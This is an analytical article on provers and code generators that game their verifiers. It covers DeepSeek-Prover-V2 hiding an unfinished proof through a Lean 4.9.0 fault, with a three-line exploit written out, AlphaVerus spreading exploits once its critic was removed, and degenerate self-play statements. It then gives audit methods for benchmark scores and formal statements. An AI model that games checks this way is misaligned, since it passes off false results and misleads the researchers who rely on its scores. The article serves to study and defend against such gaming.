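If each round restarts from the same base model, as in the 2022 curriculum work and in *Goedel-Prover*, a habit can reach the next round only through the accumulated proofs. *Echo Chamber* (2025) offers indirect evidence that restarting makes a habit slower to dominate. It tested small models that had learned several formats for solving school arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning tended to make one format dominate. No format dominated after three rounds of expert iteration, each starting from the original model, though accuracy was also lower. The team suspects that the restarts explain the slower shift but did not test this separately.

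A restart does not help if the exploits are still in the data. Suppose that after the first round of the second example, someone fixes the loophole but keeps the old proofs, and the next round adds 500 honest ones. Exploits would still make up 46% of the training data. The old proofs have to go through the repaired filter too, as do any proofs from elsewhere. *Goedel-Prover* restarts from a base model, but its first training proofs came from another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, and any exploits among them would have survived every restart. Even a small share of exploits may matter, since Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that hacking examples amounting to only about 1% of fine-tuning data are enough for the behaviour to return in later reinforcement learning.

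BFS-Prover-V2 has a procedure for getting past performance plateaus that could also remove proofs that exploit a loophole. When progress stalls, the current prover solves all past problems again, the new proofs replace the old ones, and a fresh model is trained on them, starting from the base model. This would discard every exploiting proof if the filter had been repaired first. Otherwise it would make things worse, because a prover that had learned the exploit would use it on problems that earlier versions had solved without it. Xin, Zheng and colleagues also discard tactics to which the model assigned a very low or very high probability. This might remove an exploit while it is new and again once it is routine, but not while it is spreading.

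If the weights carry over from step to step, as in most reinforcement learning, cleaning the data is not enough, and the operator has to return to an earlier version of the model. Wang and colleagues did this after their prover learned to exploit gaps in the checks and its pass rate surged at around step 80. They repaired the filter, resumed training from step 80, and tested both versions on 1,024 training statements. The exploiting model, at step 100, produced 999 proofs that passed the old checks, but only 286 of them passed the repaired filter. The resumed model, at step 96, produced 702, of which 499 passed the repaired filter. The repair cut the share of rejected proofs from 71% to 29%. The remaining rejections may include harmless proofs, since the new filter is stricter, or the model may already have partly learned to exploit the gaps by step 80. Resuming from an earlier step would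 have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The operator has to correct or delete a flawed statement and remove every proof of it from the pool, because rechecking the proofs of a vacuous statement would change nothing. The operator also has to recompute difficulty records after either rechecking proofs or repairing statements. *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, for example, retires problems that the model solves on every attempt in two consecutive rounds. If the model passed those attempts through an exploit, the loop would stop training on a problem that the model has never solved.

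## Provers found exploiting loopholes

The best-documented case of a prover exploiting a checker loophole was discovered because its developers published two of the faulty proofs as examples of a new skill. On 30 April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two provers, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), the larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formalized problems from the Putnam Competition for North American undergraduates. This was far more than any earlier system had solved.

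Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", the paper reports that the 7B model unexpectedly solved 13 problems that the 671B model had missed, which raised the total to 62. The 7B model was in its direct mode, in which it writes the proof without first planning it in ordinary language. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat` and `Cardinal.natCast_inj`, which the larger model's proofs did not. Both come from mathlib's theory of the sizes of finite and infinite sets. The team took this for a technique that helps with problems about finite sets.

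The scores already looked odd. Each figure here comes from 1,024 attempts per problem.

| Model and mode | ProofNet test problems proved | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, direct | 24.7% | 23 |
| 7B, with planning | 29.6% | 11 |
| 671B, direct | 31.2% | 16 |
| 671B, with planning | 37.1% | 49 |

On ProofNet, both models do better with planning, and the larger model does better in both modes. On PutnamBench, the small model solves twice as many problems without planning as with it. Without planning, it also beats the larger model, which is almost a hundred times its size. Without the 13 extra problems, it would have solved 10, about as many as one would expect.

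The day after the release, Wang Jingting tried the 7B model and read the two printed proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat server, he pointed out that both relied on the tactic `apply?` and proved almost nothing else. Jason Rute noticed that the proof used hardly any of the problem's assumptions. He wrote that either the formal statement or DeepSeek's proof-checking software was wrong.

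### How the error message disappeared

`apply?` helps people write proofs by searching the library for lemmas that fit the current goal and printing them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can keep working, and Lean should then warn that the theorem is incomplete.

In Lean 4.12.0 and earlier, a proof could suppress that warning. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the investigating in the thread, reduced the trick to three lines.

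```
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. `Type*` means a type at some unspecified level. The second line serves no mathematical purpose, but it adds a level to the proof that the statement doesn't mention. Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, then processed the rest as follows.

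1. `apply?` finds no proof of `False` and closes the goal with an internal placeholder. Lean normally inserts this placeholder after it has reported an error, and then hides later messages about the same proof to spare the user a cascade of them. But `apply?` had not reported an error.
2. Lean tries to add the theorem to the environment and fails because of the stray universe level. The placeholder hides this error too.
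3. Since Lean never adds the theorem, the kernel never checks it, and the warning about `sorry` never appears.

A script that checks Lean's messages therefore finds no error and no `sorry`, and counts the theorem as proved. Lean 4.9.0 does print the `sorry` warning if the second line is missing. The 7B model's proofs used `Cardinal.toNat` in place of `Type*`. This function turns a cardinal number into a natural number. Every universe has its own cardinals, so writing `Cardinal.toNat` without further detail leaves the universe level open.

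Participants in the thread took about a day and a half to find the cause. They first suspected the program that passes proofs to Lean, then a limit on the number of messages, because a failed `apply?` can print hundreds of suggestions. They also confused the fault with a newer one that Zhu found while investigating, in which `#print axioms` in Lean 4.19.0 reported no axioms for a theorem that contained `sorry`. DeepSeek's model could not have used the newer fault because DeepSeek ran a much older version of Lean. Zhu at first thought that the universe level in the proofs was a coincidence. After finding that `Cardinal.toNat` stopped Lean from reporting the problem, he withdrew much of what he had written and concluded that the model had discovered and exploited the original fault.

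Rute first called this a soundness bug. Patrick Massot, a mathematician and Lean developer, objected that the term refers to the kernel, which had accepted nothing. He was right, and the distinction matters when judging whether Lean's logic failed, but not in a training loop, which rewards whatever its filter accepts.

Rute (2025) noted in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary for DeepSeek, that newer versions of Lean no longer had the fault, but that nobody seemed to have known about the exploit. DeepSeek used a version about nine months old, in the same testing environment as for its previous prover. Staying with one version makes results comparable and avoids repairing thousands of old proofs, but it also keeps every fault that Lean's developers have since fixed.

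### How the scores changed

George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, obtained the larger model's 49 proofs from DeepSeek and ran them through SafeVerify. On 3 June he reported on Lean Zulip that all 49 had passed, so none had used the loophole. He had also compared them with the original problems and found that two of the formal statements had errors that made them much easier than intended. After DeepSeek's team tried the corrected statements, the model's score fell to 47 of 657.

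DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025, and GasStationManager, who wrote SafeVerify, summarized the changes in the same thread. According to the summary, DeepSeek acknowledges that the 7B model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems but maintains that the 671B model's outputs did not show this behaviour. GasStationManager doesn't say how many of the 7B model's 13 extra problems remain solved.

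DeepSeek had published 439 miniF2F solutions, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half. Participants searched them for `apply?` and found it in only one, a solution to a validation problem. SafeVerify, which GasStationManager adapted to Lean 4.9.0, rejected the same file because the theorem was missing from the result. The other solutions passed, although one needed a computer with more memory. DeepSeek withdrew the bad proof, which lowers the validation score from 222 to 221 of 244. The headline result, 88.9% on the test half, did not change.

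Some of the public alarm was therefore exaggerated. InfoQ (2025) quotes Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, relaying a suspicion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense" and hid a `sorry`. The suspicion was reasonable for the printed examples but wrong for the 49 proofs that made up the main score. *Goedel-Prover-V2* soon broke the record with a reported 86 PutnamBench problems, and by December 2025 Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved 637 of an enlarged set of 672.

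### Did training reinforce the exploit?

Several facts suggest that training reinforced the exploit, rather than the model just happening to write it among thousands of evaluation attempts. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's earlier provers, explained on Lean Zulip that the previous version judged proofs by Lean's warning messages and that the new one should use the same mechanism. A training filter of this kind would let the exploit through. Xin had not seen `apply?` in any of the earlier model's proofs, so its use was new.

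The withdrawn miniF2F proof is more direct evidence. The task is to show that n non-negative numbers whose product is 1 have a sum of at least n. The model stated the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means as a lemma, with the exponent `1 / m` for a natural number m, and left its proof to `apply?`. Lean rounds that exponent down to 0 when m is 2 or more. The lemma then means that any m non-negative numbers have an average of at least 1, which is false if they are all 0. No correct proof of the lemma exists, so this attempt could only succeed through a loophole.

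According to the results in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, this problem counted as solved during curriculum training. The paper reports that 220 problems in the validation half were solved during that training and that the finished 671B model solved two more, both from the AIME competition, with 8,192 attempts each. The faulty proof belongs to a different category, in which all 18 problems had already been solved during training. Unless DeepSeek replaced the proof before publishing it, the filter accepted this exploit during training.

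GasStationManager attributed the proof to the 671B model because the paper lists the validation results under that model's name. But the proof more likely came from a small 7B prover, since 220 of 244 is 90.2%, the figure the paper gives for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, working with that prover.

Kelly Davis concluded from the paper's wording that DeepSeek trained the direct mode by expert iteration and used GRPO only for the planning mode. If so, accepted proofs that used the exploit would have entered the direct mode's training data and could have spread it, and "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning" credits the wrong stage.

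It is much less clear whether the exploit became more frequent. Rute was surprised not to see more of it, since it could prove anything. Leni Aniva, who develops a tool for connecting provers to Lean, guessed that training had not gone on long enough. The 7B model's scores suggest that it rarely used the exploit outside certain topics. In direct mode it left 61 of the 244 miniF2F test problems unsolved after 8,192 attempts each. If one in 1,000 of its attempts at each problem had contained a working exploit, it would almost certainly have "solved" them all. The exploit seems to have been tied to statements about finite sets, where `Cardinal.toNat` looks like a natural thing to write.

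This is consistent with a loophole that works on any statement but that the model tries on only a few. Training very probably rewarded the exploit at least once. To find out whether training also made the exploit more common, DeepSeek would have to count how often `apply?` appears in the accepted proofs from each training round.

The same model also exploited contradictions in benchmark statements. In the discussion with Rute and GasStationManager mentioned earlier, a participant reported that the model had proved a wrongly formalized miniF2F test problem, `mathd_algebra_275`, by deriving a contradiction. Kimina, a rival prover, had not solved it. Zhu suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught DeepSeek's model to recognize such errors. DeepSeek's revised paper shows another case, CombiBench's periodic-word problem, in which 0 counts as a period. These proofs are valid, and honest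 proofs by contradiction also require looking for contradictions among assumptions. Two examples can't show whether training made the model unusually good at finding them.

### AlphaVerus without its critic

The problem is older than these provers and also affects loops that produce verified programs. In program verification, the counterpart of the formal statement is a specification of what a program must do, and a verifier checks that the program meets it. A specification can be too weak, just as a statement can be too easy. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

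*AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that translates verified programs from Dafny, which has many existing examples, into Rust programs for the verifier Verus, which has few. Llama 3.1 70B writes candidate translations, and a search procedure uses the verifier's error messages to repair those that fail. Programs that pass become examples in the prompt for later rounds, so the system improves without changing the model's weights.

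AlphaVerus accepts a translation only if it passes both the verifier and a critic, a set of checks that the translation matches the source program. With the critic in place, AlphaVerus translated about 45% of DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, and the number of successful translations rose steadily from round to round. The resulting dataset contains 247 translated programs, 102 records of errors and their repair, and 579 "exploit pairs". That is more than twice as many exploits as accepted programs, although one program can give rise to several.

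When the team removed the critic, the system began to hack its reward. The paper describes a snowballing effect, in which one exploit that passes the verifier becomes an example in the prompt, later translations copy it, and their successes add more such examples. After the first hack was fixed, the system moved on to others, including writing trivial specifications and using rare debugging statements that permit infinite loops. A program that never finishes never returns a wrong answer, so a verifier that no longer requires termination will accept it for almost any specification.

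This is a useful comparison for theorem provers for two reasons. The exploits spread through the prompt alone, so freezing a model's weights doesn't protect a loop that feeds accepted outputs back as examples. The same model under the same verifier also behaved well or badly depending on whether the critic was present, which is much better evidence of cause than finding bad proofs after the fact. But the experiment deliberately removed the critic, so it shows what the loop does without that safeguard and doesn't measure how many exploits got past it when it was there.

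More recent work on training with verified code treats the danger as known. SpecRL, for example, gives vacuous specifications no reward from the start.

### Systems that invent their own statements

In self-play, a model writes the statements as well as the proofs, so it has another way to make its task easier. The best-known example is STP (Self-play Theorem Prover), which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma introduced in 2025. It uses one language model as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a known theorem, its proof and a lemma used in the proof, and writes a new, related statement. The prover tries to prove the new statements and learns from its successes by expert iteration. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes a separate conjecture generator, explains that STP's conjecturer aims for statements that are "barely provable" for the current prover.

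Aiming for barely provable statements excludes the crudest degenerate ones. The prover always proves a triviality like 2 + 2 = 4 and never proves a false statement, so neither qualifies. Starting from a library theorem and one of its lemmas should also keep the conjecturer near real mathematics. But a statement with a well-hidden contradiction can still count as barely provable.

*LeanConjecturer* reports a milder failure in STP, mode collapse. The conjectures tended to concentrate on a few topics even though the starting theorems were diverse. Training was also unstable because the data kept changing as the conjecturer and prover learned.

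A simple model helps to explain why this can happen without any cheating. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) represents theorems as points in a network and the conjecturer as a random walk between related ones. The connection between theorems x and y has a weight w(x, y), the same in both directions, and the conjecturer moves from x to y with probability

$$P(x,y)=\frac{w(x,y)}{\sum_z w(x,z)}.$$

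If the walk can reach every theorem from every other, then by a standard result it visits each theorem, in the long run, in proportion to the total weight of its connections. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 theorems are trivial variants of each other, each connected to the other 99 with weight 1. Another 1,000 theorems are more interesting but have only five such connections each. The variants have a total weight of 9,900 and the others 5,000. Ignoring the few links between the two groups, the walk spends about 66% of its time on the trivial variants, although they make up only 9% of the theorems. The paper gives conditions under which such a system proves more theorems with each iteration, but most of those theorems could still be near-copies.

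In the clearest experiment on degenerate statements, Bailey, Wen and colleagues removed the model that graded new statements, and easy "A or B" conclusions came to dominate. These statements were legitimate theorems with correct proofs, so a proof checker could not have rejected them. The team therefore had to rely on a model to judge which statements were worth proving.

A checker loophole would probably do more harm in self-play than in a loop with a fixed set of statements. If the prover uses an exploit in a tenth of its attempts, whatever the statement, false statements pass 10% of the time instead of never, so they look barely provable. The conjecturer is then rewarded for writing false statements, which the prover can get past the checker only by using the exploit. With a fixed set, the operator could at least compare the results with what people know about the problems.

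### Possible, used, rewarded, more frequent

Accounts of reward hacking often conflate four claims: that an exploit was possible, that a model used it, that training rewarded it, and that it then became more frequent. The evidence for each claim differs considerably from case to case.

| Case | Did a model use it? | Did training reward it? | Did it become more frequent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions in the 2022 curriculum | Yes | Yes, under the loop's rules | Unknown |
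| *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, hidden `sorry` | Yes | Very probably | New since the previous version, but nobody has published counts |
| *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, contradictory benchmark problems | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Graph2Tac, contradictory axiom | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, gaps in the checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *AlphaVerus* without its critic | Yes | Yes, by reuse in the prompt | Yes |
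| Self-play without a grader, "A or B" statements | Yes | Yes | Yes, to over 80% of statements |
| Trail of Bits, mismatch in compiled code | Only in a search for bugs | Not reported | Not reported |

In the DeepSeek thread, Rute also mentioned Graph2Tac, a prover he had worked on. The team had found that it was using an axiom equivalent to `False`, which they had not thought to exclude. Rute considered DeepSeek's case much more surprising, since a prover can use a contradictory axiom without any unusual behaviour from Lean or any other checker.

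LongCat-Flash-Prover, from Meituan, is the only theorem prover in the table with a published before-and-after comparison of a checker loophole. The jump in its pass rate is further evidence that the exploit spread, because mathematical skill seldom improves so abruptly.

The soundness bugs researchers found in Lean's kernel in 2026 belong with the last row. They show that models can find holes in a kernel when someone asks them to. A prover rewarded for accepted proofs has a similar incentive, but it usually makes short attempts at given problems and isn't told to study the checker's source code. GasStationManager expects this difference to matter little. In the thread that Rute started, he argued that any model trained by reinforcement learning will use an exploit once it finds one, because the training loop counts the resulting proofs as correct. That is a sound prediction about what happens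 after discovery, but how soon a prover discovers an exploit depends on how unusual the required output is. The `apply?` exploit required only an ordinary tactic that appears in many people's drafts.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

This short list doesn't show that provers rarely exploit loopholes. A case becomes public only if someone reads the proofs or runs a stricter check, understands what went wrong, and publishes it.

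The DeepSeek exploits came to light largely by chance. The company released its miniF2F solutions but not its PutnamBench solutions, which contained the 7B model's exploits. If the team had chosen other examples for the appendix, outsiders would have had only one faulty proof among 439 to find. In the same Lean Zulip thread, Auguste Poiroux recalled a prover that kept writing a suspicious `inferInstance` in its proofs, but he did not remember which prover it was or whether anything had been wrong. Most teams that notice such a habit have little reason to write a paper about it.

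Published cases also tend to concern faults that someone has already repaired, so exploits that a team hasn't noticed or can't fix are missing from the record. Trail of Bits named the patched Lean version when it announced its short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. This is responsible, because publishing an open loophole would help anyone who wanted to cheat. DeepSeek and Meituan likewise described exploits that they had understood and dealt with.

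Corrections can also erase evidence. DeepSeek removed the `apply?` proof from its archive, so anyone who downloads the current version for an audit will not find it. *ProofGate* audits 635 published proofs of miniF2F problems by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina, but an audit of released solutions covers only evaluation. The accepted proofs from training, where amplification happens, usually stay inside the company.

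Estimating how common the problem is from published cases requires knowing how many teams look for it and how many publish what they find. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 teams train provers and four of them publish a case. If every team looks carefully and reports whatever it finds, 10% of teams have had the problem. If only a quarter look carefully, and half of those that find something publish it, the same four reports imply that 32 teams, or 80%, have had it. Nobody knows the real numbers.

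The rate also depends on what one counts. In DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions, one proof in 439 (0.2%) used the loophole. In Meituan's run, 71% of the proofs that passed the old checks failed the new ones, though some of those proofs may have been harmless. An average of the two figures would be meaningless, because the first comes from a finished model's selected solutions and the second from the middle of a run that had gone wrong.

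The literature relies heavily on one example, DeepSeek's exploit. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, published 15 months after the episode, cites it as the formal-proving case in its review of reward hacking. A team that stores its accepted proofs could easily produce better numbers by rechecking a random sample from each round with a stricter filter and publishing the share that fails, even if that share is zero.

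## Auditing a reported score or a claimed solution

Outsiders usually see a benchmark score, or a Lean file presented as the solution to an open problem, rather than the proofs that a prover trained on. They can check either one in the order below, starting with the statement because there is little point in rechecking a proof of the wrong theorem.

1. Read the final statement and every definition it uses, and try the smallest cases, such as 0 or the empty set.
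2. Compare the statement with the original source. Go back to the earliest version of the problem, and search the literature for an existing solution.
3. List the axioms behind the proof. Ordinary mathematics needs only Lean's three standard ones.
4. Recheck the proof against a trusted copy of the statement, with a second kernel if possible.
5. Read any proofs that are much shorter than the problem would suggest, and look for an unusual tactic or lemma that many proofs share.
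6. Correct the faulty statements and run the prover on them again.

An auditor checking a score can begin by reading the formal statements of the solved problems, because a misstated problem that the prover failed to solve can't have raised the score. Rerunning the prover on corrected versions of the faulty problems is fairer than simply not counting them, since it may solve those too. DeepSeek's larger model could not solve the corrected versions of the two faulty PutnamBench problems, so its score fell by two.

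According to Lean's documentation for Comparator, its guarantee covers only the theorems named in a configuration file, which also sets the permitted axioms, so an auditor should read that file. A plain text search for `sorry` can raise a false alarm. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examines the Lean files that OpenAI released in August 2026 for ten new results. The main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no `native_decide`, but `sorry` appears in another folder, which holds the unproved statements for Comparator.

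Rechecking a score can add successes as well as remove them. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's proofs or disproofs of 147 of them. Comparator rejected the submissions for five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, so the corrected score is 144.

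Neither tool compares a statement with its source. Adamczewski used the statements as he found them. He thinks some are probably wrong, and that the wrong ones are probably easier to settle. He argues that the benchmark can still compare models, because such errors are unlikely to favour one model strongly. That is plausible but not certain, since DeepSeek's small prover exploited a contradiction in a miniF2F problem that the rival prover Kimina had failed to solve. The errors matter more when counting how many real conjectures the models settled. An earlier system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled 44 of the same 492 statements, and its developers report that a human review of all 44 found no misformalizations. But they released only 38 of the proofs, so outsiders can't recheck the other six.

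A score may also count formal statements rather than solved problems. AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine formal statements of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, trace them to seven problems and consider four of those unambiguously resolved. A fifth depends on what "density" means. The system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. Of the remaining two problems, it settled two of three parts of one and only a variant of the other.

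### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved a formal version of number 124. The problem starts with different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$, called bases, which are all at least 3 and satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

We may pick any distinct powers of each base and add them all up. Can we reach every sufficiently large whole number this way?

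The difficulty depends on whether the powers include $d^0 = 1$. If they do, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. Suppose an increasing list of whole numbers starts with 1, and each later number is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it. Then every positive whole number is a sum of different entries of the list.

Let the list contain all powers of all the bases, with repeats where powers coincide, and let x be any entry. For a base d, let $d^m$ be its first power that does not come before x, so $d^m \ge x$. The earlier powers of d add up to

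$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\ge\frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, by the assumption about the bases. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, and the criterion applies. We can therefore reach every positive whole number, including the small ones.

In the harder version, only the powers from $d^k$ onwards are available, for some k ≥ 1. The bases then must have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. For example, the fractions for the bases 3, 4 and 7 add up to exactly 1. With k = 1, the same calculation guarantees only that the entries before x add up to at least x − 4, which is too little for Brown's criterion. No sum equals 1, 2 or 5, and the question is whether such gaps eventually stop.

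The harder question goes back to *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996). Erdős published the easier one on his own in two problem collections in 1997.

Mathematicians noticed the difference within hours. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean chat server, announced on the morning of 30 November that Aristotle had proved the problem "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard replied 41 minutes later that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement, and someone should check the literature for an existing solution. He also noted that the proof was very short. About three hours after the first message, Bloom explained that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions. He rated it competition level and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about it before. Terence Tao, in a passage quoted on Hacker News,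 wrote that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and omitted a key hypothesis in two.

The formal version was therefore a fair translation of a question that Erdős had published. An auditor who compared it only with the 1997 collections would have found the same easy question, and would have needed the 1996 paper to see the difference. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the problem in 1997, but called this pure speculation. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the formal statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis. Aristotle's proof never used it, so the proof also works without it.

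Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's current entry in the collection, has a separate theorem for each version. It credits the solution of the easier version to Boris Alexeev, the mathematician who ran Aristotle. Some of the publicity was less precise. The mathematical physicist John Baez had to correct a post that credited Harmonic's results to Axiom Math. In the correction, he quotes Harmonic's announcement that Aristotle had solved "multiple open Erdos problems", and adds that it solved one of them, number 480, with a trivial proof that exploited a formalization error. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Alexeev wrote the final statement for problem 367 by hand to guard against such exploits.

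### Misstatements that provers exposed

The Formal Conjectures team regularly runs AlphaProof and other provers on its collection, looking for proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalizations. So if a prover settles an open problem from the collection, the first thing to suspect is the formal statement.

*Formal Conjectures* classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed. Of these, 252 arose in translation, 23 from conventions that the source left unstated, and 16 from the source itself. (The 511 merged corrections mentioned earlier come from a different count.)

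AlphaProof exposed an error in a draft of Erdős problem 918, which concerns the chromatic number of infinite graphs. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two joined vertices different colours. In the draft, the problem was to find a graph with ℵ₂ vertices and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every subgraph on ℵ₁ vertices has chromatic number exactly ℵ₀. ℵ₀ is the size of the set of whole numbers, and ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the next two infinite sizes. No such graph exists. If any ℵ₁ of its vertices are coloured with ℵ₀ colours, some colour must cover ℵ₁ of them. No two of these are joined, so the subgraph on them needs only one colour. Replacing "exactly ℵ₀" with "at most ℵ₀" restores the problem. Only one of the two papers in which Erdős posed it has the correct wording.

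For problem 728, the mistake was in the source. The problem asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where a and b are each larger than εn and a + b is larger than n + C log n, for given positive constants ε and C. If ε is less than 1, a = b = n is a trivial solution for large n, because the two products are equal and 2n exceeds n + C log n. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n for a second constant C′, which rules out this choice when n is large.

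Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) records that Kevin Barreto announced a proof on 4 January and that a further run produced a formal proof on 6 January. A contributor called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched the literature and found none. Such searches are worthwhile. Of 100 open problems that the Formal Conjectures team set aside as a test set, 17 now count as solved, and for three of those someone had already published the answer.

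Errors in definitions can affect many statements at once. One definition in the collection required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd. But Lean assigns a coefficient of 0 to every power above a polynomial's highest, so no polynomial met the definition, and any theorem with the definition as a hypothesis was vacuously true. To catch such errors early, contributors now prove small test statements about new definitions. The collection contains 2,144 of these tests, more than a quarter of its 7,559 statements.

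### What happens to a score after a correction

Benchmark maintainers can repair a faulty statement immediately or wait for the next version. Immediate repairs make old and new scores hard to compare. PutnamBench has contained 658, 657 and 672 problems at different times, so a count of solved problems means little without the benchmark version.

Formal Conjectures instead publishes frozen versions and corrects errors only in the next one, so everyone faces the same problems, including the faulty ones. The team released a frozen set of 100 statements, excluding open problems, then audited it and found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid and at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. The best model in the team's comparison, Claude Opus 5 with access to Lean, proved 68 of the 100. The weak statements can have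 added at most three points to its score, and because of the unprovable ones, no model can score above 96. The team's conclusion that the errors hardly affect the comparison seems right for this set.

Harmonic repaired miniF2F statements that had become trivial or impossible in Lean and divided the 488 problems differently, putting 48 in the test set instead of 244. A score on the new test set therefore isn't comparable with one on the original, even for the same prover.

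Reviewing statements before release avoids some of these problems. Reviewers examine each new problem before it enters the public leaderboard run by Lean's developers, and readers can open the solved statements and, where available, the proofs. For their benchmark of 68 open conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from Formal Conjectures and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, still warned in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that these 18 might contain errors because its team are not Lean experts. It was seeking further review. Bloom is well placed to notice when a statement expresses the wrong problem, but someone who knows Lean's conventions may be more likely to notice an overlooked case of 0.

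### How people vetted the large proofs of 2026

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, but the theorem itself fits on one line. With mathlib's definitions written out, it reads

```
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The three conditions after `ℕ` exclude 0, and the rest of the statement leaves little room for a hidden mistake. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Lean checked the proof, that it uses only the three standard axioms, and that a comparator matched its statement with mathlib's, so nobody had to trust the agents to state the goal correctly. Buzzard reviewed the proof and confirmed that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. He was unusually well qualified to review it because he holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, as The Next Web's *The man paid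 to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports.

For its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI took the statement from Formal Conjectures and changed only the imports, labels and notation. Because other people wrote the statement before the proof existed, there is no reason to suspect that it was adapted to fit the solution. Readers still have to check which version of the problem the proof solves. The official Millennium Prize problem offers four alternatives, A to D, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. A and B are separate statements about fluids without such a force.

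Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the groups from which all finite groups are built, is far more work to check because of the 5,600 lines of definitions mentioned earlier. These include definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families. It is unclear whether anyone has checked the definitions carefully.

The proof itself rules out many errors in these definitions. The hard half of the classification is the claim that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition replaced a sporadic group with some other group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so it would have no correct proof. But the hard half can still be proved if the list is too long. In the extreme case, an entry that accidentally covered every finite group would make the theorem trivial. Readers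 should therefore look first for definitions that are too broad. Proving the other half, that every group on the list is finite and simple, would expose such an entry. In a 2024 discussion on the Lean chat server, Johan Commelin pointed out that an earlier formal statement, from a project called Formal Abstracts, covered only the hard half.

OpenAI's October 2026 Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture needs a similar check. The conjecture says that a certain approximation problem is NP-hard, which means that any problem in NP can be translated into it by a fast program. An auditor has to check that the formal definition of NP-hardness limits the translation's running time. Without that limit, the translation could solve the original problem by brute force and then output a ready-made example with the matching answer, which would make the theorem easy to prove.

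### Auditing a random sample

Anyone who has learned a little Lean can check the one-line formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in minutes, because what it should say is well known. The statements in a training set are not well known, and each must be compared with a different source. At five minutes per statement, checking the whole Goedel-Prover set would take one person about 68 years of full-time work, while checking 300 of them would take 25 hours.

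A random sample can put a limit on the error rate of the whole set. Suppose that a share p of the statements is wrong. The chance that a sample of n contains no wrong statement is $(1-p)^n$. If the readers find none, we can reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest remaining value is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 statements and no errors, the limit is therefore about 1%. It depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the set, as long as the set is much larger. If the readers find k errors, the limit is the value of p that solves

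$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05.$$

The table gives the resulting limits at 95% confidence.

| Wrong statements found | 100 read | 300 read | 1,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 5.6% | 1.7% |

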